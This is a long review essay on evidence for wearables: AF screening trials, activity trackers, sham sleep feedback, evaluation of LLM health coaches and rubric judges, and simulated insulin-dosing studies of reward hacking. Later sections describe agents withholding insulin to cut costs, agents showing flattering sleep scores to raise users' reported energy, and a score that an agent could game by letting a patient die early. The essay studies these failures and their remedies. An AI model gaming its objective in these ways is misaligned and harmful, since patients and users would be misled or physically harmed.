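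The benefit becomes smaller still when it is spread over everyone who wears the monitor. EQUAL's watches produced 7.3 additional AF diagnoses per 100 wearers. If all of those people took apixaban and it worked as well for them as in ARTESiA, it would prevent:

0.073 × (0.0124 − 0.0078) ≈ 0.00034 strokes per wearer a year

That is about one stroke prevented per year for every 3,000 wearers. In EQUAL, 219 people wore a watch for six months, so the expected number of strokes prevented was about 0.04. The investigators measured detection because their trial could not have measured any later outcome, such as stroke.

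### Does the length of an episode matter?

A few minutes of AF may be much less dangerous than a few days of it, which would explain the difference between ARTESiA and the old warfarin trials. The people diagnosed in LOOP's monitored group had a median AF burden (the share of time spent in AF) of 0.13%, or about two minutes a day. ASSERT, an earlier study of people with pacemakers, found that the risk of stroke was clearly higher only after an episode longer than 24 hours, when it was about three times the risk of people without AF.

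The treatment trials have not confirmed such a simple pattern. In ARTESiA, patients with longer episodes did not have a clearly higher stroke rate or benefit clearly more from apixaban, although every episode at enrolment lasted between six minutes and 24 hours. In NOAH-AFNET 6, about one in ten patients had already had an episode of at least 24 hours, and their stroke rate was also only about 1% a year. These groups had few strokes, so the analyses could have missed a real difference. AF may partly be a sign of a diseased heart that forms clots for other reasons, in which case its duration would be an imperfect measure of stroke risk.

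Episode length does affect which people a device finds. Suppose that someone makes 28 brief ECG recordings over two weeks, as in STROKESTOP, and that each recording has an independent chance of catching AF equal to that person's burden:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − burden)^28

At LOOP's median burden of 0.13%, occasional recordings have about a 4% chance of detecting AF, compared with 95% for someone who spends 10% of the time in AF. An implanted recorder detects it in both people. Occasional recordings therefore mostly find people with a lot of AF, which Langén and colleagues suggest may be an advantage. If so, a less sensitive test could favour the more dangerous AF cases, the reverse of the length bias described earlier, in which screening favours the less dangerous tumours.

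Smartwatches missed short episodes of AF in Find-AF 2 Watch. A developer who lowered the detection threshold to catch them would report higher sensitivity and more diagnoses, but perhaps mostly among people with little to gain from an anticoagulant. An agent scored on how many AF cases it found would choose LOOP's implanted recorder over a hand-held ECG, even though the trials have not shown that the recorder prevents more strokes.

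However, the AF that a watch finds is not necessarily substantial. *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* describes Pulsewatch, a trial of a smartwatch system in older stroke survivors. Of those monitored for 14 days, 6.67% had AF, and the longest episode lasted only 27 minutes. The developers had designed the software to avoid false alarms, partly to spare patients anxiety. In related work, the same team had found that AF alerts made people rate their physical health as worse. This harm is small, but it can affect everyone who receives an alert.

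### Overdiagnosis, or trials that were too small?

The results of the outcome trials can be explained in two ways. Most device-detected AF may never have harmed anyone, in which case finding it cannot prevent many strokes. Or finding it may prevent strokes, but the trials were too small, too short or too diluted to show it. We can compare these explanations by estimating how many strokes each trial's extra treatment could have prevented if the AF carried as low a stroke risk as in ARTESiA, and how many if the risk was as high as in the warfarin trials.

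| Trial | Extra years of treatment | Strokes prevented if AF was mild | Strokes prevented if AF was dangerous | Observed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOOP | 750 | 3 | 23 | 17 fewer |
| GUARD-AF | 80 | 0.4 | 3 | 3 more |
| AMALFI | 105 | 0.5 | 3 | 5 more |

The years of treatment are rough estimates, calculated as if each additional patient took the drug for three years in LOOP and one year in GUARD-AF. AMALFI's investigators reported extra treatment time more directly, as an average of half a month per person over two and a half years.

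GUARD-AF and AMALFI could not have distinguished the two readings. Each group had roughly 35 strokes in GUARD-AF and 65 in AMALFI, and chance often shifts such counts by more than three. Their neutral results are therefore almost no evidence on whether the AF they found was dangerous. LOOP is more informative. Its 17 fewer events are closer to 23 than to 3, but the 95% range, from about 33 fewer to 4 more, includes both.

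ARTESiA is better evidence on this point because everyone in it had AF. Apixaban, an anticoagulant, prevented more than a third of the strokes, which rules out the strongest version of the overdiagnosis reading, that subclinical AF is harmless. The results also suggest that most people with subclinical AF would not have a stroke even without apixaban. At 1.24% a year, about 12 in 100 would have one within ten years, and some of those strokes would have causes other than AF. Apixaban would prevent four or five of them. The remaining patients would take the drug for a decade, with its risk of bleeding, without it preventing a stroke.

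Both readings are therefore probably partly true. Many diagnoses are probably overdiagnosis, and the minority that matter produce a benefit of a few per cent, too small for the trials to detect. Not everyone without a stroke was overdiagnosed, because AF can also become permanent, cause breathlessness or contribute to heart failure.

Ferguson argues in *Apple to Oranges*, a commentary on EQUAL, that detecting AF early is not overdiagnosis if earlier treatment lowers the patient's risk. This is right for a patient who would otherwise have had a stroke, but EQUAL did not test whether treating its 21 patients lowered their risk.

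More data could show how much of each interpretation is correct. Researchers could keep counting diagnoses after the monitoring stops, as epidemiologists do for cancer. If the patches in AMALFI only found AF earlier, the control group should gradually catch up. After two and a half years it was still 1.4 percentage points behind, but AF can cause no symptoms for longer than that. Researchers could also check whether the trials with the largest increase in anticoagulant use have the largest fall in strokes. LOOP fits this pattern, but STROKESTOP does not.

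A bigger screening trial would be the most direct test, and the most expensive. To have a 90% chance of detecting a 7% reduction in strokes, it would need to follow about 140,000 people with the same stroke risk as LOOP's control group for five years. If the true reduction were only 4%, it would need more than 400,000. For almost all of these participants, screening would not change their diagnosis or treatment, so their results would add only noise to the comparison.

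Randomizing only people whose watch has already found AF would avoid most of that waste. ARTESiA needed 4,012 participants and an average of 3.5 years to show an effect on strokes. A similar trial among watch wearers could record how long each person's episodes lasted and compare the strokes prevented with the bleeds caused for each episode length. Developers could then base the alert threshold on those outcomes instead of on agreement with an ECG. The trial still wouldn't measure the pacemakers, worry and false alarms among people without AF, because that requires comparing wearers with non-wearers.

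## Studies of wearable feedback and AI coaching

In the AF trials, doctors decided whether a reading led to treatment. Most people with a tracker look at their step count or sleep score and decide for themselves whether to walk more or go to bed earlier, sometimes with encouragement from an AI coach. Many randomized trials have tested this kind of feedback, but they usually measured activity or weight over weeks or months, not illness.

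### Activity trackers and step counts

Trackers seem to make people walk more. In *Wearable Devices to Improve Physical Activity and Reduce Sedentary Behaviour*, Longhini, Marzaro and colleagues (2024) summarized 51 reviews covering 302 separate studies. The median effect was 1,312 extra steps a day and 58 extra minutes a week of moderate or vigorous activity. They rated 72.5% of the reviews as critically low in quality, so the exact number is uncertain, but *Physical activity interventions for older adults* cites a pooled estimate of 1,297 steps, which is almost the same.

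These results concern the metric being tracked. A tracker displays steps, its wearer tries to take more of them, and researchers then count steps. Longhini and colleagues judged whether the gain was large enough to matter using a threshold of 1,235 steps a day, which they took from the average effect in an earlier review. A gain that meets this threshold is about as large as trackers usually produce, which is not evidence about anyone's health.

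*Wearable Activity Tracker–Based Interventions for Physical Activity, Body Composition, and Physical Function* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 23 trials with 4,566 older adults. Compared with usual care, programmes with a tracker raised daily steps by 0.58 standard deviations immediately afterwards, but by only 0.23 at later follow-up. They did not clearly change body mass index, body fat or results on two tests of physical function, such as repeatedly standing up from a chair. The function tests come closest to a clinical outcome, because difficulty getting out of a chair affects an older person's daily life. Tracker programmes were no better than conventional exercise or behaviour programmes without a tracker.

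*Effectiveness of Wearable Trackers on Physical Activity in Healthy Adults* reports a similar pattern in younger groups. Only four of its 12 trials reported weight, and together they showed no significant change, though many of the programmes lasted only about three months. The extra walking may still have been worthwhile, because regular activity lowers the risk of heart disease and diabetes even in people who stay the same weight.

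### IDEA: less weight loss with an armband

The two-year IDEA trial, reported in *Effect of Wearable Technology Combined With a Lifestyle Intervention* (Jakicic, Davis and colleagues, 2016), enrolled 471 adults aged 18 to 35 who were overweight or obese. For the first six months, everyone had a low-calorie diet, exercise targets and weekly group sessions, and kept a diary of food and activity. Everyone then received phone calls and text messages. One group recorded food and exercise on a website, while the other was offered an armband that measured activity and displayed the results.

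The investigators had designed the trial to detect an extra loss of 2.3 kg in the armband group. That group lost 2.4 kg less.

| Month | Average weight lost, website group | Average weight lost, armband group |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (armbands introduced) | 8.6 kg | 8.0 kg |
| 12 | 8.3 kg | 6.7 kg |
| 18 | 7.3 kg | 5.4 kg |
| 24 | 5.9 kg | 3.5 kg |

The 95% range for the final difference is 1.0 to 3.7 kg, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. But the armband group was already slightly behind at month six, before it received the armbands. By then, its weekly moderate or vigorous activity had also fallen by 30 minutes, while the website group's had risen by 68. The armbands cannot have caused these early differences, and whatever did may have contributed to the later gap.

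In IDEA, only 191 of the 237 people in the armband group received the device and wore it for at least a day. Half of those wore it on 170 days or fewer, out of about 550, and typically for four hours at a time. IDEA therefore tested the effect of offering an armband to people who already had a good programme, not the effect of constant feedback. It also doesn't show that self-monitoring fails, because people in the website group monitored themselves too.

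Records of behaviour would not have revealed that the armband group lost less weight than the website group. Activity and diet did not differ significantly between the groups over the whole trial, and Jakicic and colleagues could not explain the difference in weight. At 24 months, the armband group reported eating 544 fewer calories a day than at the start, compared with 374 fewer in the website group. A coaching system scored on reported calories would have favoured the armband despite the smaller weight loss.

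Weight is also a marker, not a clinical outcome. NHLBI's *Innovative Approaches for Diet, Exercise, and Activity (IDEA)*, a US government record of the study, lists hypertension and diabetes among the reasons for exclusion, so few of these young adults were likely to become seriously ill within two years. Screening for depressive symptoms produced 22 alerts in the armband group and 11 in the website group after the armbands were introduced. The difference was not significant in any six-month period, and one person could account for several alerts, so these counts are only a reason to measure mood in future trials.

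Jakicic and colleagues mention an earlier nine-month trial in which adding a wearable to group sessions did increase weight loss. Participants in that trial who had the sessions alone lost only about 2 kg, compared with about 8 kg in IDEA's first year. A tracker may help more when the rest of the programme is weak.

A more recent weight-loss trial shows why developers should not judge coaching by the users who meet their goals. Bizhanova, Burke and colleagues (2026) found in *Wearable-Measured Physical Activity Goal Adherence and Body Composition Change* that people who met their tracker's activity goals more often lost more body fat over 12 months. Yet body fat and waist size fell less in the intervention group than in the comparison group, particularly among men. People who meet their goals may be more motivated, just as the CAST patients whose extra heartbeats were easy to suppress were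 at lower risk from the start.

### False sleep scores

A sleep score could affect people more directly, by changing how tired they feel. Researchers test this by assigning false scores at random, so that the scores are unrelated to how people slept.

*Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) describes an experiment in which 63 people with insomnia were falsely told, at their usual rising time, that they had slept well or badly. This feedback influenced how they rated their symptoms during the day. Massive Science, a popular science site, describes a 2005 study by Christina Semler and Allison Harvey at Oxford with a similar result. Telling people with insomnia that they had slept poorly impaired them the next day, regardless of how well they had slept.

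Healthy sleepers may be less suggestible than people with insomnia. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, gave 54 healthy sleepers a false sleep score, either good or bad, and told them it reflected their usual sleep. The bad score did not make their minds more active at bedtime or change how well they said they slept. With about 27 people in each group, though, a difference had to be about three-quarters of a standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study also measured effects at night, whereas the insomnia studies measured them the following day, so the results don't contradict each other.

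The 2018 experiment compared good reports with bad ones but had no group that received no report, so its result could mean that bad scores make people feel worse, that good scores make them feel better, or both. If good scores do make people feel better, asking users how they feel is not a safe way to score an agent. An agent rewarded for its users' reported energy could increase its reward by showing them flattering scores, and a user with untreated sleep apnoea would then see good scores every morning despite the condition.

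Real feedback can be useful when people get help understanding it. In a randomized trial of people with insomnia, symptoms improved more in those who received wearable data with guidance than in those who received sleep education (Spina, Andrillon and colleagues, 2023, *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*). The trial measured symptoms that patients feel, so it is more relevant than one that measured a sleep score. But participants received the data and guidance together, so the benefit may have come mainly from the guidance.

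### Orthosomnia and anxiety surveys

Some clinicians worry that trackers make sleep problems worse. *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, the protocol for the Spina trial, warns that comparisons with the general population can feed anxiety and lead to a perfectionistic pursuit of sleep, known as orthosomnia. The term comes from case reports, which can establish that a patient worried about tracker data and describe how the worry developed, but cannot show how common this is or whether the same person would have worried about sleep without a tracker.

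Surveys of anxiety and health-care use among AF patients with wearables cover more people, but they cannot easily separate cause from effect. Anxious patients may be more likely to buy a watch, and patients with worse symptoms may both wear one and see their doctor more often. Matching wearers with similar non-wearers removes only the differences that researchers have recorded. A trial that assigns watches at random, as EQUAL did, could show whether the watches affect anxiety and health-care use if researchers also measured anxiety and counted appointments in both groups.

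### How Google tested its health agent

Language-model coaches can discuss a wearable's readings with the person who has to act on them. *Exploring Large Language Model as an Interactive Sports Coach* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found older health chatbots had small to moderate effects on activity, diet and sleep, although the effects tended not to last. It also cites a review that criticized the field for short studies focused on usability.

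The Google prototype that Xu and Heydari describe is one of the most thoroughly tested of the newer coaches. It divides the work among three language-model agents:

- A data science agent turns a vague question, such as whether the user is getting fitter, into a statistical plan, then writes and runs the code.
- A domain expert agent interprets the results using medical sources and the user's records.
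- A health coach agent asks about goals and obstacles before it recommends anything.

A fourth component, the orchestrator, chooses one agent to lead and gives the others supporting tasks. The lead agent checks the combined answer for gaps, and the orchestrator then stores the user's goals and preferences for later conversations.

To test the whole system, the team built 50 personas from the data of participants in Google's insulin resistance study. A language model played each persona in conversations with the prototype and two simpler systems, and ended each conversation when it judged that the persona's needs were met. Twenty lay raters and five coaching and fitness experts then read the transcripts without knowing which system had produced them. The lay raters chose the prototype as best overall in 49% of cases and the experts in 80%, compared with 33% expected by chance.

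These percentages measure which transcript the raters preferred. The raters were reading about somebody else's health, and nobody followed the advice. The experts ranked the single-agent version last in 67% of cases, but the lay raters liked it about as much as the other simpler system. A company that relied on lay users' preferences would have missed a weakness that was obvious to professionals.

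A separate test of the domain expert agent shows how much trust and accuracy can differ. Lay raters judged 97% of the agent's answers trustworthy, compared with 39% of an ordinary Gemini model's, but rated the ordinary model's answers slightly better grounded in the user's data (99% compared with 96%). The agent was designed to cite medical sources, and the raters also preferred its citations. Citations are useful if they are correct, but a system trained to earn trust could learn to add them whether or not they support the advice.

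Real people talked to the health coach agent in 90-minute sessions. Of its 31 conversations, 26 ended naturally, compared with 23 for an ordinary model. Xu and Heydari interpret this as higher engagement, but the difference is three conversations. They acknowledge that they have not studied whether the system changes behaviour over time.

Other developers rely on similar substitutes for health. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used star ratings from seven students. In *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 days of conversations with 20 patients, using one language model to play the patients and another to score the agent. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026) asked clinicians and coaches to judge plans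 built around a modelled "health age". The paper proposes a follow-up to measure whether users keep to their habits and whether their health age improves. Using health age as a measure would repeat the problem with the step-count trials, because the system would be judged on the score it coaches people to improve.

### Rubrics as objectives

Experts are too slow and expensive to check every answer, so developers increasingly have a language model grade answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. Rubrics are also proxies, and some are easy to exploit. The rubric in *A Task-Oriented Multi-Agent Framework for Complex Wearable Health Analysis* (2026) gives an answer three points out of five for trustworthiness if it cites one health indicator, and four if it cites several. An answer without a recommendation gets the lowest mark for actionability. If a healthy person asks about a harmless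 dip in heart rate variability, the best answer may be that they don't need to do anything. An agent trained on this rubric would learn to cite more metrics and recommend something anyway.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google Research, built a more careful rubric, RubricsTree. They wrote more than 100 yes-or-no criteria with the help of health experts and 4,000 real user questions. A language model selects the criteria relevant to each question, and the score is the weighted share of those criteria that the answer meets. Its agreement with a panel of six experts was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.29 for an older automated judge already used in industry. Only one of the six experts was an experienced physician.

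Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the judges scored worse answers lower. In one test, they withheld the user's sensor and health data from the agent and compared its scores with those it received when it had the data.

| Type of question | Change in score without user data, older judge | Change in score without user data, RubricsTree |
|---|---|---|
| Medical explanation | +11.7% | −13.5% |
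| Health data | +15.2% | −26.8% |
| Advice or action plan | +14.1% | −12.9% |
| Symptoms | +15.1% | −8.4% |

The older judge gave higher scores to the answers written without the data for all four types of question. Across all the tests, which also included unsafe instructions and false readings, it scored degraded answers higher in 9 of 16 comparisons. Using it to improve a health agent could have trained the agent to ignore its user's measurements.

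RubricsTree avoided this error, but its weights barely reflect how harmful each failure would be. Each branch of the tree divides its weight equally among the criteria below it. Suppose a rubric has two branches, one with two criteria and the other with ten, and all of them apply. Each criterion in the small branch counts for 25% of the score and each one in the large branch for 5%. If a check for emergency symptoms were in the large branch and a check on tone in the small one, failing the emergency check would lower the score only a fifth as much as failing the tone check.

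These weights matter more when the rubric is used as a training objective. Zhang and colleagues used RubricsTree as the reward in reinforcement learning for three small language models, and the models' scores on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, rose by 40% to 67%. The improvement on a second rubric is reassuring, but both rubrics assess what an answer contains, not what happens to a person who follows it.

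*Bloom* (2025) describes a four-week randomized trial in which 54 people used an activity app with or without a language-model coach. Comparing the two groups isolates the coach's effect, which ratings of transcripts cannot do. But with so few people, only a fairly large effect on activity would be easy to detect, and four weeks is far too short to observe an effect on heart disease or diabetes.

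### Do scores displace people's own judgement?

Critics of tracking argue that people coached towards a score stop paying attention to how they feel. The false-feedback experiments partly support this, since even a meaningless score can change how people with insomnia feel. But they don't show that people keep trusting a score for months when it conflicts with their own experience. *Wearing Trust* (2026), an interview study of 31 older adults in China, describes the reverse, with wearers using bodily experience to decide how far to rely on a device. All of them had used a wearable for at least four months, so the study excluded people who quickly gave up on one.

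If displacement does happen, useful information is lost. In the evaluation of *HiMe*, the open-source health agent, even the best language model was poor at inferring tiredness, readiness and stress from sensor data, so an agent needs to ask its user about them. The Google prototype does ask, but in one published example it asks whether the user feels rested only after telling them that their deep sleep and readiness score are below the recommended range. The false-feedback results suggest that this order could bias the answer. Users may also ask an agent to help them improve the score itself. For example, one question in Google's collection is what time to go to bed to improve a sleep score.

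How much this matters depends on the metric. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a cuff reading gives people information they could not get from how they feel. A step count measures the behaviour the person is trying to change, and the trials show that people can act on it. For sleep, feeling rested is part of the outcome, and studies have not shown that raising a commercial sleep score predicts better health. An agent should therefore give more weight to whether a person feels rested than to a poor score.

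A wearables company could test the claim about displacement by hiding the sleep score from a random half of its users for a few months while their devices kept recording. Each morning, before opening the app, all users would report how rested they felt. If the users without a score felt better and functioned as well during the day, showing the score would be doing harm, even if the users who could see it were sleeping longer.

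## Simulation experiments with reward hacking in insulin dosing

People can ignore a coaching app's advice, but an agent that sets insulin doses acts directly on the body, so a flaw in its objective can do harm within hours. Researchers cannot ethically test flawed objectives on real patients, so they use a computer model of a patient. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced this model as a test of reward hacking, in which an agent optimizes a proxy and does worse on the true goal than ordinary behaviour would. Three later papers have used it to test remedies.

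### The virtual patient and the two rewards

The virtual patient has type 1 diabetes, so the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. The patient eats meals and wears a glucose sensor whose readings contain random errors. Every five minutes, the agent receives the last four hours of readings and doses (96 numbers) and chooses how much insulin to give. The simulator then calculates how the patient's glucose changes. An episode lasts 5,760 steps, or 20 days, unless the patient dies first. The test is based on a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved.

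In the three later papers, the true reward is a health-risk score with a minus sign. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, identify it as the Magni risk function, which turns a glucose level in mg/dL into a single number:

risk = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln glucose)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

true reward = −risk

The risk is zero at about 139 mg/dL. It reaches 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL, and 56 at both 50 and 400.

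The proxy is the expected cost to the patient. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit for low glucose at $1,350. With those prices, the proxy is:

proxy reward = −($0.32 × units of insulin + $1,350 × expected emergency visits for low glucose)

This formula has no term for high glucose. Someone who uses 40 units a day spends $12.80 on insulin, and a 1% daily chance of an emergency visit adds $13.50. Giving less insulin reduces both amounts, because insulin causes most low glucose in these patients. The cheapest treatment is no insulin, which would kill a real person with type 1 diabetes. The proxy is still informative under ordinary dosing, probably because low glucose is both dangerous and expensive.

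### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated environments: motorway traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, the video game Riverraid and insulin dosing. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong quantity or covered only part of the system, such as traffic near a junction. The team then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks.

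With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. In four of those cases, three in traffic and one in the epidemic, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the fifth, insulin dosing, it fell without a sudden drop. Sudden drops are a serious problem for developers because tests of a smaller version don't reveal them. But a single glucose proxy is too little evidence to conclude that insulin dosing is free of sudden drops.

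The glucose result is also less alarming than it sounds, because Pan and colleagues made health risk the proxy and cost the true reward, rather than the reverse. They took the point of view of a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. Larger agents further reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose but used so much more insulin that the total cost rose. At the prices in the study, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, so the larger agents must have used more than that much extra insulin for each visit they prevented. Many doctors would call this good but expensive treatment, and it counts as a failure only because the researchers chose cost as the true reward.

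Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents before use by comparing each agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. They scored each detection method by how often it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. One method scored 88% in the epidemic simulation but 57% in one of the traffic tests. They did not test these methods on insulin dosing, where comparing individual actions has a particular weakness.

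### Optimizing the cost of treatment

Laidlaw and colleagues made cost the proxy and glucose risk the true reward. For their reference policy, they trained a neural network to imitate a standard type of dosing controller, which works roughly like this:

dose = a × (glucose − target) + b × (sum of past differences from target) + c × (rate of change)

The controller's three terms respond to the current glucose level, to prolonged periods above or below the target, and to rapid rises or falls. The simulator's designers had tuned the controller's settings. The baseline is a network that imitates the controller, and the learning agent began as a copy of that network.

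When the agent optimized cost freely, its total risk was more than eight times the baseline's. The table gives the median of five training runs for each method, with the sign reversed so lower is better. The last column divides the total by 5,760 steps, which assumes the patient survives all 20 days and the whole score comes from glucose.

| Method | Total risk (thousands) | Average risk per step |
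|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.6 | 12.6 |
| Cost optimized freely | 599.0 | 104.0 |
| Cost, with a penalty for unusual doses | 74.8 | 13.0 |
| Cost, with a penalty for unusual situations and doses | 47.6 | 8.3 |
| Agent trained on the true reward | 43.4 | 7.5 |

A constant glucose level of about 590 mg/dL would give an average risk of 104, which is consistent with the agent saving money by withholding insulin. This behavior is a clear case of reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

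### The penalty for departing from the baseline

Their remedy follows from the guarantee described earlier, which weakens as the agent's behaviour moves away from the reference policy. The agent maximizes:

proxy reward − λ × √D

D is the chi-squared divergence, the measure of departure from the baseline, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Nobody can calculate D exactly for a patient with so many possible glucose histories, so the method estimates it in a loop:

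1. The baseline treats virtual patients, and the program records each situation and the dose it gave.
2. The current agent does the same.
3. A second neural network learns to tell the agent's records from the baseline's. Its output gives an estimate of how many times more often the agent produces a particular combination of situation and dose than the baseline does. Call this the ratio.
4. The program averages (ratio − 1) over the agent's records to estimate D.
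5. It subtracts λ × ratio / √D from the proxy reward at every step.
6. The agent trains for a while on the reduced reward, and the loop starts again.

In an invented example, glucose is above 300 mg/dL in 1% of the baseline's records and 20% of the agent's. The ratio is 20 for those records and 0.81 for the rest, and D is 3.65. The agent loses 10.5λ for each step above 300 mg/dL and 0.42λ for any other step. It can still save money in familiar situations, but it receives a much larger penalty when saving money depends on very high glucose.

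Language-model developers usually apply a different penalty, which compares the answers that the new and old versions would give to the same question. For insulin, the equivalent penalty compares the doses they would give in the same situation. This works badly because small differences accumulate. Each slightly smaller dose looks normal, but after enough of them the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. In the experiment, this penalty prevented the disaster but did not improve on the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no penalty based only on actions can guarantee an improvement. Clinical reviewers who check an agent's doses one at a time could miss the same slow drift.

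The penalty that also covers situations achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. However, this figure is for the best of seven values of λ, which the researchers chose using the true reward. Only three of the seven beat the baseline. Total risk was about 48,000 with λ at 0.01, 164,000 at the weakest setting (0.0005), and 113,000 at the strongest (0.05). In theory, a very strong penalty should keep the agent close to the baseline, so the poor result at 0.05 probably reflects a training problem.

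The theory's formula for λ, like the guarantee, requires the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. For this proxy, a λ of 0.01 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.98.

### Repairing the reward from comparisons

A penalty leaves the flawed reward in place and limits how far the agent can pursue it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, correct the reward itself:

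corrected reward = proxy reward + correction

The method trains an agent on the current reward, then shows an evaluator pairs of treatment records, one from the agent and one from a reference policy. The evaluator picks the better record in each pair. A neural network learns a correction that makes the total rewards agree with these choices, using the formula:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(total reward of A − total reward of B))

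A new agent then trains on the corrected reward, and the process repeats.

Many corrections to the proxy reward could explain the same evaluator choices. Suppose the agent's week of treatment is cheap but leaves glucose very high, while the reference policy's week costs more and is safer. The proxy gives a higher reward to the cheap week, but the evaluator chooses the safer one. The correction could either raise the reward for the safer week or lower the reward for the cheap one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed their method to prefer lowering the cheap week's reward, because raising the other would train the next agent to copy a reference policy that may be mediocre. The method also discourages changes where the proxy already ranks a pair correctly. Both preferences weaken as more comparisons are collected, so that the method can correct other kinds of error the proxy may have.

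In the glucose test, each round used 1,521 comparisons of records up to about a week long. After two rounds, the repaired reward produced better treatment than the reference policy and every alternative the team tried, including Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty. The team had chosen the penalty's settings using the true reward, an advantage their own method did not have. However, their reference policy was weaker because it had learned from only a handful of the controller's records, and a penalty that keeps the agent near a poor baseline limits how much treatment can improve.

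A program, not a person, made all of these comparisons, using the true reward with some random error. A doctor who spent one minute on each pair would need about 25 hours for one round. The repair was also incomplete. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained agents for longer on the repaired glucose reward, the results eventually got worse, which did not happen in the traffic or epidemic simulations. Their standard training run had 1.5 million steps, or about 14 years of simulated treatment, compared with 50 million steps in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues. A corrected reward may therefore look safe only because no agent has yet optimized it hard enough to expose the remaining errors.

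### Preparing for the worst compatible reward

Liu and colleagues neither correct the proxy nor trust it. They assume that the true reward could be any function with a given correlation r with the proxy under the baseline, and they train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst such function. They reduce this to a formula for the smallest possible gain over the baseline:

guaranteed gain = r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(D − G²)

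G is the gain in the proxy, and both gains are measured in standard deviations under the baseline. The first term is the part of the proxy gain that should carry over to the true reward. The second is the largest loss of true reward that the rest of the change in behaviour could cause.

In the earlier invented example of an agent that lowers resting heart rate, the correlation between heart rate and health was 0.77. Recommending exercise training to everyone gave G = 1.06 and D = 2.0, so the formula gives a guaranteed gain of +0.21. Recommending the rare heart-slowing drug gave G = 4.38 and D = 99, for a guaranteed gain of −2.33. The drug's actual effect was −2.08, close to the worst possible at that correlation. An agent trained to maximize the guaranteed gain would recommend exercise training.

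For insulin dosing, Liu and colleagues set r at 0.9, the value that gave the best worst-case result. Choosing r this way doesn't require the true reward, an advantage over how Laidlaw and colleagues chose λ. But if the real correlation is lower than 0.9, the guarantee doesn't hold. Liu and colleagues' agent had a better worst-case score than the earlier penalty method, but its results on the actual glucose risk were only competitive. The method is best understood as protection against a bad proxy, since it did not clearly improve the virtual patient's health.

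Liu and colleagues also found a weakness that affects both methods. The second neural network, which estimates how unusual each situation is, was trained too little in the original experiments. Training it more thoroughly made the earlier penalty more robust. In insulin dosing, the network detected no situations outside the baseline's experience for any agent. The agents may have encountered none, but Liu and colleagues caution that the network may have failed to recognize rare events. By their analysis, the error in its estimates shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the error requires 16 times as much data.

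| Remedy | What it needs | Glucose result |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty (Laidlaw and colleagues) | A good baseline and a well-chosen λ | Risk 34% below the baseline's |
| Reward repair (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Thousands of comparisons | Better than the penalty with a weak baseline, but worse after longer training |
| Worst-case optimization (Liu and colleagues) | A baseline and an assumed correlation | Better worst-case score, competitive actual risk |

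These results don't show how the three remedies rank, because the papers used different scales, and the reward repair experiments also used a different baseline and much shorter training. They do suggest when each remedy is useful. Staying near ordinary care has little downside when that care is good. If it is poor, developers need new information about what good treatment looks like, and comparisons are one way to get it.

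### What 20 simulated days leave out

The three repair studies use money as the proxy, so they model an agent with a target for lower costs, such as the one Counsel has promised its business partners, more closely than an agent that tries to raise a sleep score. Pan and colleagues used a body measurement as the proxy, but their true reward was money. None of the four papers tests whether improving a body measurement makes a clinical outcome worse.

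The "true" reward is also a surrogate, since it is calculated entirely from glucose. Its ranking of treatments matches mortality in one of the large drug trials, NICE-SUGAR, but not in another, ACCORD. In NICE-SUGAR, the risk at the average glucose level is 1.9 for the intensive group and 0.1 for the other group, and more of the intensive group died. In ACCORD, the HbA1c results correspond to average glucose of about 137 mg/dL in the intensive group and 169 in the standard group. The risks are then 0.0 and 2.0, so the score favours the intensive group, which had more deaths. This is a rough check, because averages hide dangerous swings and neither trial was about type 1 diabetes. But an agent that was perfect by this score could still have chosen the deadlier treatment in ACCORD.

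The score may be open to reward hacking. In the version Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe, every reward after a patient's death is zero, the same as for perfect glucose. Unless the program subtracts a separate penalty for death, an agent could improve its total score by letting a patient with persistently high glucose die early.

The simulation is also much simpler than real diabetes care. It covers twenty days, which is too short to show the eye, kidney and nerve damage that high glucose causes over years. The virtual patient has no other illnesses, undergoes no tests and never worries about a reading. Nobody reviews the doses, and the agents lack the built-in limits of real insulin pumps. The experiments cannot show how often reward hacking would happen with real devices, because the researchers chose these proxies to study reward hacking.

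### What a simulator of overdiagnosis would need

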